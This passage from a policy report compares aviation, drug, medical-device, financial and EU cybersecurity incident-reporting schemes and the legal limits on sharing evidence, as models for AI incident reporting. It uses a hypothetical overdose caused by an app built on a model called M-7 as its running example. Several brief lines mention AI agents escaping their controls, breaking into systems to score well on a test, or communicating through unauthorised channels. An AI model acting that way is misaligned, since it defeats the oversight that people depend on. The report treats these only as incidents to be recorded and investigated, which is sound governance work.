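Singapore has proposed an AI arrangement modelled on aviation, and the roles carry over well. In the DoseHelp case, the child's country would be the state of occurrence, the app company's country the state of the operator, and the developer's country the state of design. A rule requiring the state of occurrence to notify the other two, and requiring them to reply with what they know, would have brought the three separate reports together. The difficulty is in reproducing the conditions that make these roles work in aviation.

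The ASRS bargain attracts pilots because the FAA, which can suspend their licences, promises not to. AI engineers have no such licence. They have reason to fear their employers, who in turn have reason to fear fines and lawsuits, so an AI scheme would have to offer engineers and employers different protections. It could still have an independent body receive the reports, as ASRS does, because that arrangement does not depend on licences.

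Certification gives every aircraft a known type and a serial number, so investigators who find a flaw in one A320 can identify every other aircraft that shares the part. An AI developer may change a model several times a year, and the app built on it may change weekly, without anyone issuing a new certificate. Exact version numbers would help investigators identify other affected products, but only if developers kept a list of which products run on which version. Aviation's rules can also be expanded. The 2024 edition of Annex 13 extends them to certain remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026 and adds definitions of the pilot's ground station and the data link.

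Airliner accidents are hard to miss. IATA counted 51 in 2025, out of 38.7 million flights, and both figures are fairly reliable. An AI system can give a thousand people bad advice without anybody noticing, and its developer may not find out for months, if ever. An air accident also nearly always happens in one place. If the unit error in M-7 injures 40 children in three countries, there are three states of occurrence and no rule for choosing between them. The nearest equivalent in the annex is a crash on the high seas, which the state of registry investigates. For AI, that would probably mean the developer's own government, which might be the least trusted investigator even if it is the best informed.

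The most common objection is that AI has no treaty like the Chicago Convention. This matters for the duties, because without a treaty the child's country cannot require the developer's country to answer. But even with a treaty, aviation's system developed slowly and remains incomplete. Countries adopted the first edition of Annex 13 in 1951, seven years after the convention, and added the requirement for an independent investigation authority only in 2016. ICAO does not normally take part in investigations, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, and over a third of the accidents in IATA's review still had no completed report. Unlike the duties, the taxonomy and the coding rules do not need a treaty, and willing authorities could agree on them without one.

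Commercial rivalry is less of an obstacle than it may look. Boeing and Airbus sit in the same study group, partly because a crash of either company's aircraft makes people nervous about flying. AI companies share some of this interest, since a disaster at one would bring regulation on all of them. But competitors seldom learn how to build a better aircraft from another company's failure, whereas an account of how an AI agent got around its controls may reveal how the developer trained it, and may also help someone repeat the attack. Governments would want to keep some of that information secret too. Aviation's record is worst when security is involved, as it is in many of the AI incidents that worry governments most.

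## Medicines, medical devices and financial cyber reporting

The unit error in M-7 is more like a rare drug side effect than an air crash. Each doctor may see only one case and cannot be sure what caused it, so the pattern appears only when someone collects reports from many hospitals and countries. Drug regulators have pooled such reports internationally since 1968. Medical device regulators have had to adapt their forms to software, and financial authorities have designed one format for countries whose reporting rules differ.

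### Four facts make a valid drug report

Drug companies and regulators exchange electronic records called individual case safety reports, each describing what happened to one patient. Their format, E2B(R3), comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards. According to training slides from Japan's regulator, PMDA, the ICH guide to the format is meant for people who build software to create, send and receive these records.

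A full record has fields for the patient's age, sex and weight, each drug and the reason for taking it, each reaction and its dates, and a written account. Very few of these are compulsory. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026, a report needs only:

- an identifiable reporter
- an identifiable patient
- at least one suspect medicine
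- at least one adverse event, or another observation such as an overdose

Under ICH (2013), a report needs only one of several details about the patient, such as initials, age or sex, for the patient to count as identifiable. A company that lacks one of the four elements must try to obtain it and cannot submit the case until it does.

The hospital in the DoseHelp case could meet this standard with one sentence in which a named doctor reports that a two-year-old took ten times the recommended dose of a drug. The report would be valid without mentioning DoseHelp, because the minimum does not cover why somebody chose the dose. The app would appear only if the doctor included it in the written account. Drug databases may therefore already hold cases of harm from AI advice that are hard to find or count.

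Like the aviation rules, the guideline defines "serious" by listing outcomes, including hospital admission. Countries still differ on which cases a company must report. Some require only suspected reactions and others any adverse event, and the rules on urgent reports, due within 15 days, also vary. All of these countries can use the same record, which is good evidence that a common format can be adopted without first agreeing on common reporting thresholds.

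### A dictionary with paid staff

Reporters describe the same symptom in different words, so companies and regulators code each event with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It has five levels, from very specific terms to 27 broad classes. "Feeling queasy" and "nausea" fall under the same term one level up, and an analyst who wants every stomach complaint can search at a higher level. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, describe how the organisation they work for maintains MedDRA. Users request changes, medical officers review the requests, and new versions come out every March and September, with translations two weeks later.

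The version of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, so the organisation issued an extra release with 68 of them on 19 April. It also ran two webinars that week for over 1,100 people. A vocabulary for AI incidents would also need a way to add terms between regular releases, since a category such as "agents communicating through an unauthorised message board" would have had little use before July 2026.

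MedDRA is free for regulators, academics and healthcare providers. Companies pay a subscription that rises with their turnover.

### How a report reaches VigiBase

Doctors and patients can report to the drug's manufacturer or to a national centre. The manufacturer codes its cases and sends them to the regulator. National centres review the reports and forward them to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which keeps VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre describes itself as a self-funded, non-profit foundation with around 200 staff.

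VigiBase held 44 million reports in January 2026, according to Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, holds 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases, because each follow-up counts as a separate report. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) also states that nearly 1.8 million reports arrived in 2025, the agency's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals. That is about one confirmed signal for every 30,000 new reports, although some of the signals came from medical journals and other sources.

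#### Finding duplicates

The same case can enter VigiBase several times, for example when a doctor and a patient both report it, or when several companies find it in one journal article. The Uppsala centre looks for duplicates with software called vigiMatch. Barrett and colleagues' new version works in three steps:

1. It compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and one broad class of event.
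2. It scores how well they match on details such as age, sex, dates, drugs and events. A match on a rare drug adds more to the score than a match on paracetamol, and a mismatch lowers the score.
3. A model trained on known duplicates decides from the combined score whether the two reports describe the same case.

For drugs, 54% of the pairs the new version flagged were real duplicates, compared with 41% for the previous version. It found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on which country's data the team tested it on. For vaccines, 92% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates. These results are modest for a centre with decades of practice, partly for privacy reasons. The old version compared patients' initials, for instance, but VigiBase no longer contains them.

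E2B already has a simpler solution, a field for the numbers that other senders have given the same case. Barrett and colleagues used this field to find thousands of true duplicates for testing their software.

#### Why a report is not proof

An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a patient after taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Breaking a leg after taking a pill counts. Under the ICH guideline, regulators treat any event that a doctor or patient reports spontaneously as a suspected reaction, even if the reporter gives no opinion on the cause. This makes events easier to report, but it also means that the number of reports cannot be read as the number of injuries. The Saudi regulator, SFDA (2026), includes this warning with its quarterly figures.

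Analysts instead look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one event. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares that share with the share for all other drugs:

PRR = (a / n) / (c / m)

Here *a* of the drug's *n* reports mention the event, and *c* of the *m* reports on other drugs do. Suppose 5 of 200 reports on a drug mention liver failure (2.5%), compared with 10,000 of a million reports on other drugs (1%). The PRR is 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.05 to 5.9. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) counts a statistical signal when there are at least five reports and the interval lies above 1, so this drug just meets the threshold. If three of the five reports describe the same patient, 3 of 198 cases remain, the PRR falls to 1.5 and the signal disappears.

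Even if a signal passes this check, the drug may not have caused the harm. Doctors may prescribe the drug mainly to people who already have liver disease, or a news story may have prompted patients to report. The ratio also does not show how many people took the drug without trouble, since they do not file reports.

#### What the database lacks

Reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors and patients, and many do not report. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, only 1.6% of VigiBase reports with a known region came from the WHO's African Region, which has well over a tenth of the world's population. People there take fewer medicines on average, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

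Many reports also lack detail. The patient's age appears in 76.6% of them and the weight in only 5.8%. Without the child's weight, an analyst could not check whether DoseHelp's dose was wrong. The low minimum brings in a huge number of reports, but most of them contain too little information to support more than a warning. AI authorities would face the same trade-off if they accepted reports from the public.

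### Seven codes for a faulty device

If DoseHelp counted as a medical device, its maker could describe the overdose with the codes of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the US, the EU, China and Japan. The IMDRF (2026) coding guide has seven groups of codes for describing an event, and every report should include at least one code from each. The table shows what the maker might enter on the first day.

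| Group | What it covers | First entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | Problem people observed with the device | Incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result |
| G | Component involved | Insufficient component information |
| E | Patient's signs and symptoms | Insufficient information |
| F | Effect on the patient's health | Admission to hospital |
| B | Type of investigation | Not yet determined |
| C | Findings of the investigation | Results pending |
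| D | Conclusion about the cause | Not yet available |

Five of the seven entries mean "we don't know yet", and the report is still complete. The guide explains that such codes show the sender did not overlook a field. As the company learns more, it sends a new report with better codes. In one of the guide's examples, a hospital says only that a ventilator was "inoperative" and showed an error in its log. The maker codes the error and adds "insufficient device problem information", then replaces the second code with "failure to power up" when the hospital gives more details. The problem codes must describe what people observed at the time, so the company cannot replace them with a later theory about the cause.

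The guide also warns against coding a working safeguard as a fault. If a device sounds its low-battery alarm and shuts down on the same day it was charged, the battery and the shutdown are faults, but the alarm is not, because it worked. AI companies could use a similar rule when a monitor blocks an agent, recording the agent's attempt as the problem and the block under safeguards.

Manufacturers can create their own finer categories if each one sits below an existing IMDRF term. They then use the IMDRF term in their reports. This approach would also suit AI developers, who will always know more about their systems' failures than a regulator's list can cover.

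IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) reports that the group received 380 requests for changes to the terminology in the latest annual cycle and accepted 128. The group has also published a crosswalk from the upper two levels of the device problem codes to MedDRA, so that analysts can connect reports on drugs and devices. Pugh and Loh (2026), in *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance*, say the terminology is among the forum's most widely adopted guidance.

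#### Identifying a product that changes

Many regulators require a unique device identifier, a code that the maker puts on the product and records in a database. The code combines a device identifier, which gives the maker and the model or version, with a production identifier, which gives details such as the batch or serial number. IMDRF has also worked on a common data set for regulators that exchange reports. The data set draws on IMDRF's standard fields for identifying devices.

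The EU's Medical Device Regulation adapts this to software. A change that affects performance, safety, intended use or the interpretation of data, such as a new algorithm, requires a new device identifier. Small bug fixes and security patches require only a new production identifier. A foreign authority can use the device identifier to tell whether two hospitals ran essentially the same product.

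Under a similar rule for AI models, M-7 would get a new main identifier after retraining and a new secondary one after a minor fix. Someone would still have to decide whether changes to the system prompt are major or minor. Changing a few sentences in Grok's prompt made it behave very differently in May 2025, so a prompt change should probably count as major if it affects what the system tells its users.

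#### How well device reports capture AI failures

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) database from 2010 to 2023. Important fields were often empty, more often than in reports on medical devices generally.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
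|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The mix of products may explain some of the gap. Most of the reports involved a machine that identifies microbes or an app that reads blood glucose, and people who use an app at home are harder to question afterwards than hospital staff. In one case, the app's maker wrote that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting.

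The categories were a bigger problem. The FDA's form classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Of the AI reports, 91% were malfunctions and only two were deaths. In both, a relative had told the maker of the glucose app that the user had died, and nothing in the written account suggested that the app was to blame. Anyone who counted the categories without reading the accounts would still have linked two deaths to AI.

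Babic and colleagues argue that the term "malfunction" also doesn't suit typical AI failures well. A system may perform worse in a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data, or slowly get worse as a hospital's patients change. It may work well on average but poorly for one ethnic group. In each case the software runs as its makers built it, and no single patient's record reveals the fault. If a system misses 4% of tumours in one group and 8% in another, each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error.

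Better categories would help a little, but any form that covers one event at a time seems to have this limit. Authorities would also need regular performance figures, broken down by group and version. Versions matter because these products change often. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

In March 2026 the FDA improved access to its reports by launching a single platform to replace seven databases, which had together received about 6 million reports a year and cost $37 million a year to run. But Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change what device companies must submit, so a faster search alone will not supply the missing dates or categories.

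### FIRE: one format for authorities with different rules

The closest precedent for a shared AI format comes from finance. A bank that suffers a cyberattack or a failed software update may have to report it to authorities in several countries, each with its own form. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*. It covers all kinds of operational incidents, including cyber incidents. Each authority sets its own triggers and deadlines for reporting.

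FIRE has 87 items, of which 39 are optional and 48 are essential by the final report. *FIRE Field Reference* (2025), an unofficial guide to the format, counts 19 essential items in the initial report and 33 in the intermediate one. The items fall into four sections: who is reporting and to whom, what happened, what damage it did, and how it ended, including causes and lessons. One group of items covers what has changed since the previous report, so officials don't have to compare two long forms.

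Suppose a Spanish bank with a British branch uses M-7 to screen payments, and a faulty update blocks 40,000 of them. Suppose also that Spain's authority wants a first report within four hours and Britain's wants one within a day. The bank can send both authorities one record with the 19 items, because FIRE lets a sender name several recipients. In it, the bank identifies itself with a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that is the same in every country, and states what triggered the report. The Spanish authority can also require an item that Britain leaves optional, without either country having to change its law.

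FIRE's designers considered several existing lists of types of financial institution and found none suitable, partly because many countries define these types in law. FIRE therefore stores both the name of a list and the entry chosen from it. The same method would suit the legal labels in an AI record.

The FSB also published a data model, which defines each item precisely enough for software to process it. Authorities can turn the model into whatever file format they already use. The FSB's example uses XBRL, a common standard for financial reports, and includes validation rules that catch inconsistent entries. According to the FSB, a spreadsheet with an add-on could also produce a valid file.

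#### Flexibility and its cost

Authorities can adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none. An authority that wants full alignment must include every essential item, use the FSB's lists or subsets of them, and add no items of its own. Extra items are ruled out because they would lead banks back to filling in separate forms. If 20 authorities each added five questions, a bank could face 100 new ones.

A ban like this would probably be premature for AI, since investigators are still learning which facts they need. Countries could instead allow extra fields only in published extensions that other countries can reuse.

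FIRE's adoption is uncertain. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the format's benefits but names no authority that has adopted it. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review experience so far. It argues that FIRE would be useful even if no country adopted it, because banks could map each country's form to it. A bank that reports to ten authorities would then need ten mappings to FIRE, instead of the 45 needed to translate directly between every pair of forms. This would save work, but much less than sending every authority the same report.

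Companies can also use FIRE without waiting for governments. The FSB suggests that banks agree with their suppliers to report failures in this format. DoseHelp could seek a similar clause in its contract with M-7's developer, though a small app company may not have the bargaining power to get it. The clause would help facts get from the developer to the company whose customers are hurt, a problem that regulation has barely touched.

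### The EU's platform for cybersecurity reports

FIRE standardises the record without changing the reporting rules. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and, since 11 September 2026, has required manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities through a single online platform. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the platform.

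The manufacturer submits each report once, to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country of its main establishment. ENISA normally receives it at the same time. The CSIRT must then pass it without delay to its counterparts in every other EU country where the product is available. CSIRTs also share some of the information with the national authorities that enforce product rules.

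| | FIRE | Cyber Resilience Act platform |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Operational incidents at financial institutions | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in digital products |
| What triggers a report | Each authority decides | One EU law |
| First report | Each authority sets the deadline | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Second report | Intermediate, as the authority requires | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
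| Final report | When the incident is over | 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the second report for an incident |
| Delivery | The format allows several recipients | The first CSIRT forwards the report |
| Force | Voluntary for authorities | Compulsory for manufacturers |

The deadline for the final report on a vulnerability runs from the day a fix is available. A company therefore does not have to explain a problem before solving it, but one that never produces a fix might never have to file a final report. An AI scheme that used the same trigger would also need a date by which the report is due even if there is no fix.

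Sharing a report about an unfixed flaw can also be dangerous, because the report is useful to attackers and each additional recipient is another place where it could leak. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the CSIRT that first receives a report can delay forwarding it in exceptional circumstances on cybersecurity grounds, and a separate EU regulation sets out the conditions. Reports on how an agent escaped its controls would need a similar exception, which should have a time limit so that a country cannot use it to protect its own companies.

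The platform has operated for less than three months, so it is too early to know whether reports reach every country promptly. It also covers only part of what can go wrong with AI. M-7's unit error is not a security problem, so DoseHelp would have nothing to report through the platform. Even an AI agent's escape may be hard to classify, because the law's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability refers to a "malicious actor", and it is debatable whether that describes an agent that breaks into a system to score well on a test.

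### Which of these features AI lacks

All these systems start with a small amount of information and add to it. Their other shared features are less visible and have taken longer to build.

| Feature | Examples | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum core | Four elements for drugs, 19 items for a first FIRE report | The OECD's seven compulsory fields, which leave out the system's name |
| Staged updates | Follow-up drug reports, replaceable device codes, FIRE's three phases | The European Commission's draft form has initial, follow-up and final reports |
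| Stable identity | Unique device identifiers, Legal Entity Identifiers | Registration numbers for high-risk systems in the EU, but no shared identifier for models |
| Maintained vocabulary | MedDRA twice a year, IMDRF codes once a year | Several taxonomies, but no common procedure for changing them |
| Funded custodian | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, MedDRA's maintenance organisation, ENISA | None that collects reports from governments worldwide |

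The first two features are easy to copy, and AI forms largely have them already. The most urgent missing feature is probably a stable identity for models. Drug analysts can pool reports on different brands because a dictionary links each brand to its active substance. DoseHelp is like a brand, and M-7 is like the active substance. If five apps run on M-7 and each causes eight overdoses, five small clusters may attract no attention, while a single cluster of 40 would. Analysts could also calculate a reporting ratio for M-7 by comparing the share of its reports that concern unit errors with the share for other models. Analysts can't pool reports or calculate this ratio unless every report names the model in the same way.

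The analogy is limited because a drug's active substance stays the same for decades, while a model may last less than a year. By the time 40 reports arrive, the developer may have replaced M-7 twice. A registry would therefore have to show which versions descend from which, so that an analyst could check whether a fault had carried over.

A shared vocabulary would take longer, mainly because someone has to fund the staff who maintain it. The IMDRF group rejected or postponed about two thirds of the changes users requested, which suggests that volunteers merging everyone's suggestions would produce a much worse list. MedDRA's funding model looks promising for AI. Regulators and researchers would use the vocabulary for free, and developers would pay according to their turnover, which the largest could easily afford. The fees would fund the maintenance body. A committee with strong government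 representation could have the final say over that body's decisions, so that the companies paying the most don't get to define what counts as a failure.

Finding an institution to hold the reports is harder. The Uppsala centre works under an agreement between Sweden and the World Health Organization, and national centres send it reports because their countries have joined the WHO's programme. No AI body has a comparable membership. The OECD has a framework and a monitor but draws mainly on the news, and volunteers run much of the other incident collection. A small group of countries could start by paying an existing institution to hold their reports, and the growth of VigiBase suggests that membership can then expand substantially. But drug reports seldom contain anything that would help a criminal or a rival government, and countries may be much less willing to send a foreign institution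 the details of how an AI agent broke into a ministry.

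## Legal limits on sharing and using the evidence

The law may still restrict a government that is willing to share such details. Suppose DoseHelp is based in the EU, the developer of M-7 is in California, and the child lives in a country outside both. The health ministry there wants the conversation log, DoseHelp's system prompt and the developer's account of the unit error. The ministry has to know whether the holder of each item may send it abroad, what the ministry may use it for, and whether a court would accept it.

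### Sending evidence abroad

DoseHelp would probably call its system prompt a trade secret. The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. The Commission and EU countries may still exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Herbosch and Bastians note that EU regulators could pass on what they learn to their American counterparts this way. A regulator can refuse to share even when an arrangement exists.

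Article 78 also requires authorities to request only data they strictly need, and to delete it once it has served the purpose they obtained it for. If the ministry asks for the prompt a year after DoseHelp's regulator closed its case, the regulator may have lawfully deleted it. A shared record should list who holds the original and when each copy is due for deletion.

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because they can claim secrecy with little proof, while the authority has to show that it needs the material. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify such a claim, after which the authority would see the material in a secure setting. The proposal is sensible, but the criticism seems overstated, because Article 78 limits what authorities may request and how they handle it but does not give companies a right to refuse.

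The EU's Court of Justice has also limited such claims. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring company had refused to explain an automated decision, saying its method was a trade secret. The court held that an authority or court, not the company, must weigh the competing interests case by case. The ruling concerns a person's right to an explanation, so it applies to incident evidence only by analogy. Gauci also points to confidentiality rings, which courts use in competition cases to let a few named people examine secret documents. A ring could let the ministry's investigators read the prompt without giving them a copy.

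The conversation log contains personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects, with extra protection for health data such as a question about a child's medicine. Removing the parent's name may not take the log outside the GDPR. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the people in it. The ministry could do so easily by matching details in the log with the hospital's file, so the GDPR would still apply to the log.

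Sending personal data outside the EU requires one of several legal grounds:

- **An adequacy decision**, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. The United Kingdom has one. The American one covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme, so it would not cover a US agency.
- **Safeguards agreed between the authorities**, either in a binding instrument or in an administrative arrangement that a data protection authority approves. Financial supervisors inside and outside the EU drew up an arrangement of this kind in 2019.
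- **An exception for a particular situation**, such as an important public interest or a legal claim. The exceptions would suit one urgent transfer better than a monthly feed of logs.

A warning that M-7 makes unit errors in dosing questions needs none of these, because it contains no personal data. Article 78's confidentiality rules also do not stop authorities from issuing warnings. If the warning is in a separate section of the record, DoseHelp's regulator can send it on the first day and deal with the log later.

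California's SB 53 exempts reports made under it from the state's public records law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first seriously consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. LawAI, the institute that published Herbosch and Bastians' article, recommends also allowing them to share reports with agencies in other US states and to send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same flaw. Neither the current list of recipients nor LawAI's expanded one includes foreign authorities, so the ministry would have to ask the federal government or the developer, whose own copy is not subject to these limits.

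The exemption also does not apply when the report is sent to a federal agency, which would use the federal Freedom of Information Act instead. The agency might well reach the same result under that act's own exemption for confidential business information, but the test is different. Each time a record moves to another jurisdiction, someone has to check which protections still apply.

National security can stop a transfer altogether. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists public and national security and the integrity of classified information among the interests that authorities should protect. In the United States, the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A developer's log of an agent breaking into a ministry would therefore usually start out unclassified, but an intelligence agency's analysis of that log might be classified. Governments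 share classified material under special agreements, such as a 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States. The recipient normally needs the sender's consent to pass the material on.

When a report contains sensitive information, intelligence agencies often write a second version that leaves it out. An incident record could also have a second version, which might state that an AI agent used a particular flaw in file-transfer software but not which ministry it entered. SB 53 has a useful rule for redacting the safety documents that developers publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

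### Learning from a report or suing over it

Once the ministry has the evidence, other people will want it too. As Hoefer points out, a candid report helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as engineers. The AI Incident Database explains that nobody can sue for damages without establishing a harm, so a company that catalogues the harms its AI has caused does part of a plaintiff's work. The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing offers little protection, because a court can still rely on the facts in it.

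Suppose an incident would cost a company €5 million in fines and damages if it became known, the chance of somebody else discovering it is 20%, and the penalty for hiding it is another €5 million. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × (5 + 5) = €2 million, while reporting costs the full €5 million. A safe harbour, which limits the legal consequences of prompt and candid reporting, would have to remove more than 60% of that €5 million to make reporting cheaper. Reporting would also become cheaper if the penalty for concealment rose above €20 million or the chance of discovery rose above 50%. Real companies don't know these figures, and some report for other reasons, but the example suggests that a safe harbour is only one way to get more reports.

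#### The case for safe harbours

GovAI's brief of September 2026 recommends pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. It combines them with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. The combination matters because the other measures make a hidden incident more likely to be discovered. A pilot seems right because there is little evidence on how AI companies would respond.

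*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers joining a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. Herbosch and Bastians describe a weaker protection that would need no new law. The AI Office could announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them.

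The US government has recently moved from threats towards reassurance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's AI task force telling developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In November the task force discussed how operators of banks, energy networks and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters and does not describe any new legal protection. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, says the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months. That claim needs better confirmation, and a limit on regulators would not stop private lawsuits.

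The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing, but EconoTimes reports that it expires on 11 December 2026. The Act covers technical signs of a cyber threat and ways to defend against it. A description of how an agent broke into a server might qualify, but a record of M-7's unit error would not.

#### The case against

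A safe harbour can prevent the people who were hurt from using evidence they need. If the developer knew about the unit error in March and said so only in a protected report, the child's family may never be able to prove that it knew. The scheme would then put the family at a disadvantage while mainly benefiting other people.

Companies may also report to gain immunity. A company that expects a lawsuit could file a vague notice on the first day, or report hundreds of trivial events so that a serious one is already on file. The American aviation scheme limits this by excluding accidents and crimes from the protection it promises pilots. An AI scheme with the same exclusion would protect reports of near misses but not of the overdose.

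A broader worry is weakening liability when other controls are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines a proposed US framework under which the official evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute regards liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strengthening liability through a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, let victims sue individually or as a class, and give them six years from discovering the injury to do so.

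Strict liability might ease part of the conflict. A family that does not have to prove carelessness has less use for an engineer's admission that the team skipped a test. The family would still have to show that M-7 caused the overdose, so the logs would matter as much as before. A prosecutor, or a plaintiff seeking punitive damages, would still want evidence of who knew what.

#### Protecting the report but not the facts

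The most promising compromise protects what a company writes for the authority but not its other records. Under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, nobody may use a company's report to the cybersecurity agency CISA as evidence or demand it in a lawsuit. The same applies to drafts created solely to prepare the report, but not to records made for any other purpose. DoseHelp's conversation log would exist whether or not DoseHelp reported anything, so under a similar rule the family could still get it.

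EU competition law makes nearly the same distinction. Courts may not order anyone to disclose a company's confession to a cartel to the cartel's victims, but they can still order disclosure of the company's existing emails and price lists. Under German data protection law, prosecutors may use a company's data breach notice against it only with its consent.

The distinction between protected and unprotected documents is hard to apply. US law protects reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not the original medical records. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use that protection to withhold reports of adverse incidents, because state law gave patients a right to them. AI companies' internal reviews would raise similar disputes because they serve regulators, engineers and lawyers at once. A rule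 based on when and why the company created each document would at least give judges facts to check.

For AI, it is probably better to protect the report and what engineers tell investigators, reduce fines for companies that report promptly, and leave compensation unchanged. A company that lied or deleted logs should lose the protection. Some companies would still not report because they fear lawsuits. But EU courts will soon have more power to obtain evidence anyway. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

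A country's legal restrictions on how an incident report can be used don't bind courts elsewhere. A US statute can't stop a judge in another country from reading a developer's report. If the developer expects its report to reach 20 countries, it will write for the one that offers the least protection. Countries that want candid reports from each other would have to commit in their own law to respecting the sender's restrictions.

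### Getting the evidence accepted in court

Suppose the family sues the developer in a US federal court and wants to use DoseHelp's log. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, they have to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what they say it is. An engineer could testify about how the logging system works and why its results are accurate.

Since 2017, two other rules have often made that testimony unnecessary. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system produced the record and that the system is accurate. Rule 902(14) covers copies, and a certificate that the copy's hash matches the original's is normally enough. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. For a foreign record in a civil case, the signer must be subject to criminal penalties in their own country if the certificate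 is false. DoseHelp could prepare both certificates when it exports the log, which is much easier than finding the right engineer three years later.

A certificate shows only that the log is authentic. The developer can still argue that the log is irrelevant or contains hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. An entry showing that the app recommended 1,800 mg is not usually a hearsay problem, because the family is using it to prove what the app recommended, not that the dose was right. The developer's own incident report is also generally admissible against the developer, unless a statute protects the report.

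Rule 407 partly protects companies that make repairs after an injury. The family could not use DoseHelp's decision to switch off dosing answers after the overdose to prove that the app had been defective. They might be able to use it for another purpose, such as showing that a fix was feasible if DoseHelp denied it. Filling in the corrective-action field is therefore less risky than companies may assume, at least in US federal courts.

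Under proposed Rule 707, a machine's conclusion offered as evidence without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standard that applies to experts, including sufficient data and sound methods. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would probably matter little for DoseHelp's log, which records what happened, but it could matter a great deal for an analysis like METR's, in which AI agents reported what they found in transcripts too long for people to read.

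Civil-law countries, such as Germany and France, have fewer rules about what evidence a judge may consider. In Germany, the judge weighs all the evidence freely and has to explain the result. A log without a certificate would not usually be excluded, but the judge might give it little weight if nobody could explain where it came from. However, courts in some countries exclude unlawfully obtained evidence.

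Under EU law, some technical measures create a legal presumption about the evidence. If DoseHelp gets a timestamp from a provider that meets the EU's requirements for a "qualified" service, every EU court must presume that the date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since. The other side can try to prove otherwise. A 2024 amendment created a similar presumption for qualified electronic ledgers, which also covers the order of the entries. Ordinary timestamps are admissible but do not get the presumption, and courts outside the EU do not have to apply it. A US court might instead want a Rule 902 certificate for the same file.

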